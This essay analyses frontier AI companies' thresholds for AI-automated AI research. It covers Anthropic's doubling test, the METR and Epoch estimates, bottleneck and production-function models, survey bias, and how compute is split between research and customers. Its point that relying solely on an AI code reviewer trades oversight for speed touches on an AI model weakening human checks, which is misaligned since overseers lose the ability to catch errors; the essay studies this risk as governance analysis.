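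OpenAI's response at its threshold is correspondingly stronger, because it would halt further development. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. None of this obliges it to slow down, and it promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances. If it has a model past the threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to wait if its competitors can all make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

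### Whose progress, and compared with what?

In 2025 Anthropic measured the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. The doubling test in version 3.4 refers only to "AI progress", which could mean the company's progress or the industry's. METR studied the progress of Anthropic's own models in its assessment, which is also the reading that fits the safeguards.

Suppose automation doubles Alder's progress, while Birch, its smaller customer, still copies code by hand from a chat window. If the threshold measured the whole industry, Birch would cross it too, and would have to build a system for monitoring automated research that it barely does. An industry measure would be more useful to a government that wanted to know how long it had to pass a law, but it would be harder to compile because companies keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7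 times before METR arrived at 1.9. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

The baseline matters just as much. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2024, doesn't shift over time, but the chosen period may be unrepresentative. METR raised this problem with its own estimate, since growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

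Anthropic's requirement of at least three model generations prevents one unusually weak or strong model from setting the baseline. But the baseline is the fastest such stretch, which makes the test stricter than it sounds. Suppose a company has had three stretches of three generations each, all equally long, with scaleups of 5-fold, 9-fold and 15-fold a year. Its average rate is a little under 9-fold a year. Doubling a rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly factor, so double the average rate is about 77-fold a year. Double the fastest rate is 225-fold, or about 2.5 years of progress at the average rate in a single year. Some of the fastest stretch was probably luck. Using it as the baseline reduces false alarms, but it also means that some real doublings are missed or caught later.

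In principle, the fairest baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, because it accounts for everything else that has changed. It is also the hardest to estimate, because the last period without significant help from AI becomes a worse guide to the present every year.

Even a simple comparison with the past is imprecise. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so METR could not tell from those scores whether the company was above or below 2. METR also cautioned that the scores might exaggerate the real improvement because they come from tasks that are easy to check.

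### Separating automation from hiring and chips

Growth in staff and compute could explain an acceleration only if that growth has itself sped up. If a company has tripled its compute every year for a decade, the baseline already includes the effect of that tripling. The company's accounts should show whether growth has exceeded its usual rate. The company has to check experiment compute as well as training compute, since extra chips for experiments would speed up efficiency gains, and this could easily be mistaken for the effect of automation.

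The causes are harder to separate because their effects multiply. Suppose that hiring alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, that AI alone would do the same, and that together they make it 2.25 times as fast. Progress has more than doubled compared with the past. But it would have been 1.5 times as fast without AI, so AI has raised it by a factor of only 1.5, which does not meet the doubling test. Anthropic therefore does much of the separating when it estimates the rate without AI, before it applies the clause about causes.

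That clause has its own difficulty, because there may be no single correct share of the speedup to assign to AI. In the same example, removing AI lowers the rate from 2.25 to 1.5. This removes 0.75 of the 1.25 gained, so AI appears to explain 60% of the speedup. Removing the new staff has the same effect, so hiring also appears to explain 60%, and the shares add up to 120%.

METR's attempt to separate the causes of Anthropic's acceleration shows what is possible with good access. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and then considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from AI. The argument from duration is reasonable but not conclusive, since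 a big enough breakthrough could take more than a year to exploit. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by setting a low standard of proof. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that can't separate the causes should count the threshold as crossed. Further acceleration must seem likely, which is a higher standard. Someone at the company who accepted that AI had doubled the pace could still argue that the threshold was unmet because progress was about to level off.

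### Can a test of progress give any warning?

A doubling will always be observed late, because researchers have to find improvements, train a model that uses them and test it before any index changes. By then, AI has been helping with the research for months. OpenAI calls its own speed test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is worded entirely in the past tense, so any warning has to come from the company's tests of individual models.

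Anthropic also counts an expected doubling as meeting the threshold. Zinner reports that in November 2026 the company determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company that acts on a forecast can put safeguards in place before the research they are meant to govern begins.

But Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it has to look or how confident it has to be. On a literal reading, a company that expects AI to double the pace of research by 2035 has already met that condition. A company that would rather not cross the threshold can forecast cautiously, and outsiders will struggle to object if the forecasts are confidential.

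A low threshold also makes late detection less harmful. If progress is accelerating toward OpenAI's level of five times the old rate, a company that notices a doubling six months late may still have time to act before reaching that level. This depends on how quickly progress accelerates, and the feedback loop that Anthropic is worried about could make the later stages much shorter than the early ones.

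Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such threshold for AI research, though the High level in OpenAI's framework serves roughly this purpose.

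## How workflow turns a model's ability into research output

A company can speed up its research without training a better model. It can let its current model work for longer, connect it to more tools, or hand it steps that people used to do. None of these changes alters the model's weights, so a test of the model alone may miss the speedup, even when it is as large as a new model would bring.

### Getting more out of the same model

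Goemans and colleagues divide today's non-model gains into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. Their examples come mostly from hacking, weapons and general benchmarks, but each has a counterpart in AI research.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts in parallel. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, but they needed 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.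 A single agent with the same weights would presumably have closed much less in one afternoon. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and other software around the model. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions by hand. Models also improved over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the rise came from the tools, and the two probably reinforce each other. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple tools matter less as models improve, while complex systems of many agents can help more.

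Asset gain comes from giving the model something its original developers or testers don't have. Goemans and colleagues mainly have in mind governments with classified data and specialised hardware. In AI research, one such asset would be a company's private record of its experiments, including unpublished failures. A model that could search thousands of failed runs would waste less chip time repeating them. The developer holds this asset, so outside testers are the ones likely to underestimate what the model can do with it.

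Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person or group with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For automated research, that group is the developer's own staff. A test that gives the model one chip for five hours, as one of OpenAI's does, captures little of what they could do with the model.

### A list of what researchers do

Measuring how far AI has spread through a company's workflow requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but the first task listed for that job, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI company does.

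Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping customer-facing models online. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that depend on research taste, such as deciding whether a training method deserves a larger trial, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste.

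Epoch then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | Role of AI | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | It occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | It speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | It does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
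| 4 | Leads | It completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | It does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are Epoch's estimates, which it calls quite subjective. They also depend on the workplace. The same model might rate a 4 for designing an experiment at a company where it works unattended, but a 2 at one where staff copy its code from a chat window.

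A simple average of the ratings would be misleading, because some tasks limit the pace of research far more than others. Some tasks may also become unnecessary. People write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI agents may share results in other ways, so poor memo-writing might not slow research down. Epoch also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

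### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow part of a job limits the overall speedup, can be written as a formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If a job used to take one day, the part without AI still takes 1 − p of a day, and the rest shrinks from p to p/s. At Alder, the model does seven days of a ten-day research cycle in one day, so p = 0.7, s = 7, and S = 1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5.

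The same model can have very different effects in two workflows:

| Speedup of the automated part | Whole job, 60% automated | Whole job, 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 2.5 times | 10 times |

A new model that works ten times as fast as the old one would speed up the first workflow by about 13% and the second by about 74%. A company using the first workflow would gain far more by keeping the old model and raising the automated share from 60% to 90%, which would make its research about 2.4 times as fast.

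Model-level thresholds could miss this effect. A developer that tests only new models would have no reason to test again when the workflow changed, even though the change more than doubled its speed. Anthropic's doubling test could detect the effect, but it would do so late unless the company had forecast it.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that AI creates no new work for people. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. If extra reviewing takes up a tenth of the original working time, the 5.3 in the table falls to 3.4. A company can avoid this extra work by automating review as well. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The reviewer is useful as a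 second check, but a company that relied on it alone would gain speed by weakening its oversight.

Choosing what to do next is harder to delegate to a model. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model in April 2026 above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A company that let a model make all these decisions would therefore avoid some detours but also abandon many good ideas.

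### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has published several measures of its workflow that give very different impressions. One is the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Another is the share of the company's merged code written by Claude, which was more than 80% as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In March, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about their output, and the median answer was about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI.

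Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. A company whose AI writes 80% of its code has not automated 80% of its research, because before AI, researchers also spent time choosing experiments, waiting for them and arguing about the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic built a prototype of the first measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90%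 of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic built the index using internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July the company sampled 20% of the work each week, and that an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. Anthropic also compared these tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. The comparison matters because an index based on the old tasks would miss any new work staff had moved on to. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If the agent tends to give Claude too much credit, the 26% is too high, though the rise since February could still be real.

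The bottleneck formula shows that the 26% is a poor measure of speed. Suppose, generously, that these shares of tasks were also shares of working time, and that Claude made the work it led ten times as fast. If the roughly 64% at level 3 became twice as fast and the remaining 10% didn't change, research as a whole would be about 2.2 times as fast. If the level-3 work became only 1.2 times as fast, research as a whole would be about 1.5 times as fast. The result depends mostly on the level-3 work, and Anthropic's index doesn't measure how much faster that work has become.

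Anthropic believed its overall speedup was smaller than most of these numbers suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, the month of the 26% figure, the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Infobae reports that when METR studied the company that autumn, staff said research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

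The models may also need more supervision than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI gave an update in early September 2026 on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI has also said that it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. That goal doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research its agents do now. GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 out of 41 on OpenAI's debugging test is more relevant, but it doesn't show how often researchers give such bugs to the model or how much time that saves. Toner and colleagues complained in January that evidence on automated research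 came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's index is an improvement, but nobody can use it to compare the two companies until both count the same things.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much Anthropic's researchers had gained from producing eight times as much code. Kwa wanted their researcher uplift, meaning the gain in effective output. The starting point is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

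Y = C^β × O^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work (such as thinking and writing), and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^β. If β is one half, output grows by a factor of about 2.83.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and admits substantial uncertainty about it. The choice strongly affects the answer, which would be 8^(1/3) = 2 if researchers had spent only a third of their time coding.

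Cobb-Douglas also assumes a fixed answer to how easily code and other work can replace each other. They might be complements, so that more code is nearly useless without more of everything else, or substitutes, so that a researcher can make up for less thinking by running more experiments. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an extra parameter, σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when replacement is easier. At σ = 0 this becomes the bottleneck formula, which Kwa rules out because code output could then have no more than doubled.

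The remaining cases give surprisingly similar answers:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere once coding becomes fast. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding enormously faster, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

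AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. The calculation also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, about 1.83 times as many by a rough central estimate. If the same were true at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for the extra lines would be about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate would drop to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two of the increase, because the steepest growth came after AI was already writing most of the code.

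Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, so code written for fun would inflate its estimate.

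Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2 and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. The conclusion is plausible but less certain than it looks from the table's narrow range, because the table varies only σ. For example, if researchers had spent 40% of their time coding and AI-written code were 1.83 times as long, the basic formula would give an uplift of about 1.8.

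Kwa converts uplift into research speed using a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which speed depends on both computing power and labour, and grows with labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 therefore makes research about 1.77 times as fast. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

A reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong raised a simpler objection, based on product development. The reader said that easier coding had let people test more ideas more quickly, but good ideas turned up about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, some of the extra code goes into experiments that rule out bad ideas, and people with good judgement would have skipped those experiments.

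### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid counting lines of code, but they depend on people knowing how much they would have done without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become overall to themselves, their team or their managers.

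The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked respondents about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need to replace them. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

A hypothetical eight-hour day shows how both answers can be right. With AI, a researcher spends six hours on core work that would have taken twelve without it. She spends the other two building an interactive dashboard, which would also have taken twelve hours without AI but is only as valuable as one hour of unaided core work. She has done 24 hours' worth of tasks in eight, so her speed has tripled. But the value of her day has risen from eight hours of unaided core work to thirteen, an increase of only about 1.6 times.

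Value is closer to what a threshold for automated research should measure, because a dashboard that nobody would have paid for doesn't bring the next model any sooner. In its March poll, Anthropic tried to address this by asking about the kinds of projects employees would have worked on even without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think about their current tasks, many of which they took on only because AI reduced the effort required.

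METR's sample has problems too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment.

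In METR's experiment in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates of their gains with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

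The size of this error may not apply to AI companies in 2026, because the programmers had little experience with AI tools and the tools were much weaker. METR later found that programmers had become so unwilling to work without AI that it could not repeat the experiment properly, which suggests that they were getting some benefit from it. Still, the experiment shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Anthropic's median of four in March would fall to 3.6 if people overestimate their gains by 40 percentage points, or to 2.7 if they overestimate their speed by about 50%, as the programmers did.

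METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and define the question carefully. It also suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, since they may be less biased than people judging their own work.

Repeating the same question could also help, because a constant bias would cancel out when a company compared the answers. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the bias may not be constant. As AI makes low-value tasks quicker, people do more of them, so self-reported speed should rise faster than the value of the research.

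## How compute and staffing change the effect of the same model

Birch's experiments wait in a queue for chips, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten the queue. How much a company gains from a model therefore depends on its existing staff and compute for experiments.

### Labour and compute in one formula

Research has two main inputs. Labour, L, is the work of people and of AI agents that do what people used to do. The other input is experiment compute, K. Together they produce research input, R:

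R = (a L^r + (1 − a) K^r)^(1/r)

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. The parameter r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − r). Kwa used a formula of the same type for code and other work.

At r = 1, labour and compute are interchangeable, so a company with no chips could add researchers instead. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, where extra labour always helps but each addition helps less. Below 0, both inputs are necessary, so adding labour without adding chips can't raise research input past a ceiling. An AI company can substitute labour for compute by having researchers think harder about which experiments to run or test ideas on small models. But if they eventually have to run the large experiment anyway, the company needs both.

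Suppose a = 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and AI agents raise labour tenfold:

| r | σ | Tenfold labour | Unlimited labour | Double compute | Both tenfold labour and double compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | No ceiling | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | No ceiling | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

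At r = −1, ten times the labour less than doubles research input, and no amount of labour alone could double it. Adding chips as well raises research input to 3.3 times its original level, while the same chips without the extra labour would raise it to only 1.3 times.

The bottom row also shows that the same model helps a company more if the company has more compute per researcher. Birch has 50 chips per researcher and Alder has 100. If Birch is the company in the table, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies its research input by 1.8. The same increase raises Alder's research input from 1.3 to 3.3, a factor of 2.5.

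This is awkward for a threshold that counts only acceleration from automation, such as Anthropic's doubling test. Suppose r = −1 and a company gets its tenfold labour in the same year as it doubles its experiment compute, beyond its usual growth. In Anthropic's example, half of normal progress comes from training compute and half from algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency gains speed up in line with research input, overall progress is (1 + 3.3)/2, or about 2.2 times its old pace. Without AI, the new chips would have raised it to about 1.2 times. AI has multiplied progress by about 1.9, so the company misses the threshold even though its progress has more than doubled. Without the extra chips, the same agents would have multiplied progress by only 1.4.

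Even these figures are generous, because research input is not yet progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the missing step as

Ȧ = θ A^φ R^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who work at the same time and duplicate each other's efforts. If λ were 0.5, a research input of 3.3 would speed up efficiency gains by only 1.8 times, and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before. The exponent φ covers the difficulty of finding new ideas. When it is below 1, the same research input brings smaller and smaller percentage gains as algorithms improve.

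### Do labour and compute need each other?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by giving each employee much more compute, then compute and labour are probably good substitutes. With this method, they estimate σ at 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6.

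But the largest models also grew, and an experiment that once helped a company learn about its best model might now be too small to be useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. These became more expensive relative to wages. They estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. When σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments to match.

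The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first version is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute mild complements rather than good substitutes. Both later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

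Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a post for Epoch AI that labour and compute are probably complements, as inputs often are elsewhere in the economy. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited one of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. With a value like that, they argued, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts that σ into an r of −0.4 and a maximum speed of about six times today's.

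Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas adding huge numbers of AI researchers would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI workers might be cleverer and faster too. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, possibly because companies learn to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought also thinks it implausible that the maximum speed of research is less than ten times today's, given how many ways there are to economise on experiments. This last argument is the weakest, because anyone who believes in the bottleneck will have a different intuition about the maximum.

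Much of the disagreement is about whether algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips, so a fixed number of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed as a result.

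However, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. This might mean that good algorithms require big experiments, or that companies with ever more chips looked for algorithms that suited their growing supply and would have found others if their chips had run out.

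The dispute over r matters less for a threshold set at double the old pace than for predictions of an intelligence explosion. With tenfold labour, moving r from 0 to −0.4 only lowers research input from 3.2 to 2.4. The dispute matters more for Anthropic's final condition, that further acceleration must seem likely. If labour grew another tenfold, to a hundred times its original level, research input would reach 10 at r = 0 but only 3.9 at r = −0.4. Forethought prefers a range of −0.2 to 0 and expects the value of r within that range to make little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. But for a thousandfold increase, the formula already gives 32 at r = 0 and 10 at r = −0.2.

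Cunningham and colleagues asked what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They roughly calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's researchers reported becoming four times as productive between the two models. Even if they did, their productivity rose by only about 9% per point. That figure is an average, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

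*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but does not model this. An experiment would do more to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

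Asking managers about doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to distinguish between values of r. In the example above, doubling would multiply research input by 1.33 if r = −1 and by 1.41 if r = 0, and no manager can guess that precisely. The question should be about ten times as many researchers, which would multiply research input by 1.8 if r = −1 and by 3.2 if r = 0.

### Choosing better experiments

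A company short of chips can also waste less of the compute it has. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models avoid this waste, a skill they call experimental taste. They define it by the compute needed to reach a given score, so a researcher who needs half as much compute as an expert has twice the expert's taste.

TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate taste from coding ability, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, designs the experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. A second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked with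 the same coding agent and computing budget. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency doubled every fourteen months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

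In the formula, better taste has the same effect as more chips. If every experiment were 2.3 times as productive, the ceiling at r = −1 would rise from 2 to 4.6. The bottleneck would still exist, but a company could raise the ceiling without buying more chips. An auditor who counted only chips would miss this gain, even though it would be due to AI and should count towards an automation threshold.

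It is hard to say how much of the 2.3 would hold inside a frontier company. TasteVal's tasks need one chip and one experiment at a time, while companies run many large experiments in parallel. The tasks also have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

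Models have improved much more at matching an expert's result quickly than at going beyond it. Their final scores have doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this isn't obviously a weakness specific to AI, at least over 40 hours of computing.

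TasteVal also includes a small test of whether labour can replace compute, a kind of evidence the debate over r has lacked. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to abandon a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with its chip, but each attempt cost 53% more in total. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

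### Where the chips go

An AI company divides its computing power between running AI agents that do research, running experiments, training the models it will release, and serving customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion of this went to research and development and $1.8 billion to serving customers.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of the $5 billion went to final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. These figures are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect their estimates of σ, but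 a change in the ratio over the years would.

OpenAI's compute bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company was by then dividing its compute about evenly between research and customers. Research's share had fallen from roughly three quarters to half, even though spending on it rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and used most of it for research and training.

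These figures don't show how much compute goes to AI agents that do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a hypothetical leading company after AI has taken over its research. Only 5–10% of the company's chips run the AI researchers, while 35% are used for their experiments.

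A company can speed up its research by moving chips between these uses. Suppose Alder has 12,500 chips running agents, which by now do nearly all its research labour, and 100,000 running experiments. It takes 50,000 chips away from customers. With r = −1 and a = 0.5, and with labour growing in line with the chips that run the agents, the result depends on where the chips go:

| New use of the 50,000 chips | Chips running agents | Chips running experiments | Research input |
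|---|---|---|---|
| None (still serving customers) | 12,500 | 100,000 | 1 |
| All to experiments | 12,500 | 150,000 | 1.2 |
| All to agents | 62,500 | 100,000 | 1.67 |
| 30,000 to agents and 20,000 to experiments | 42,500 | 120,000 | 1.77 |

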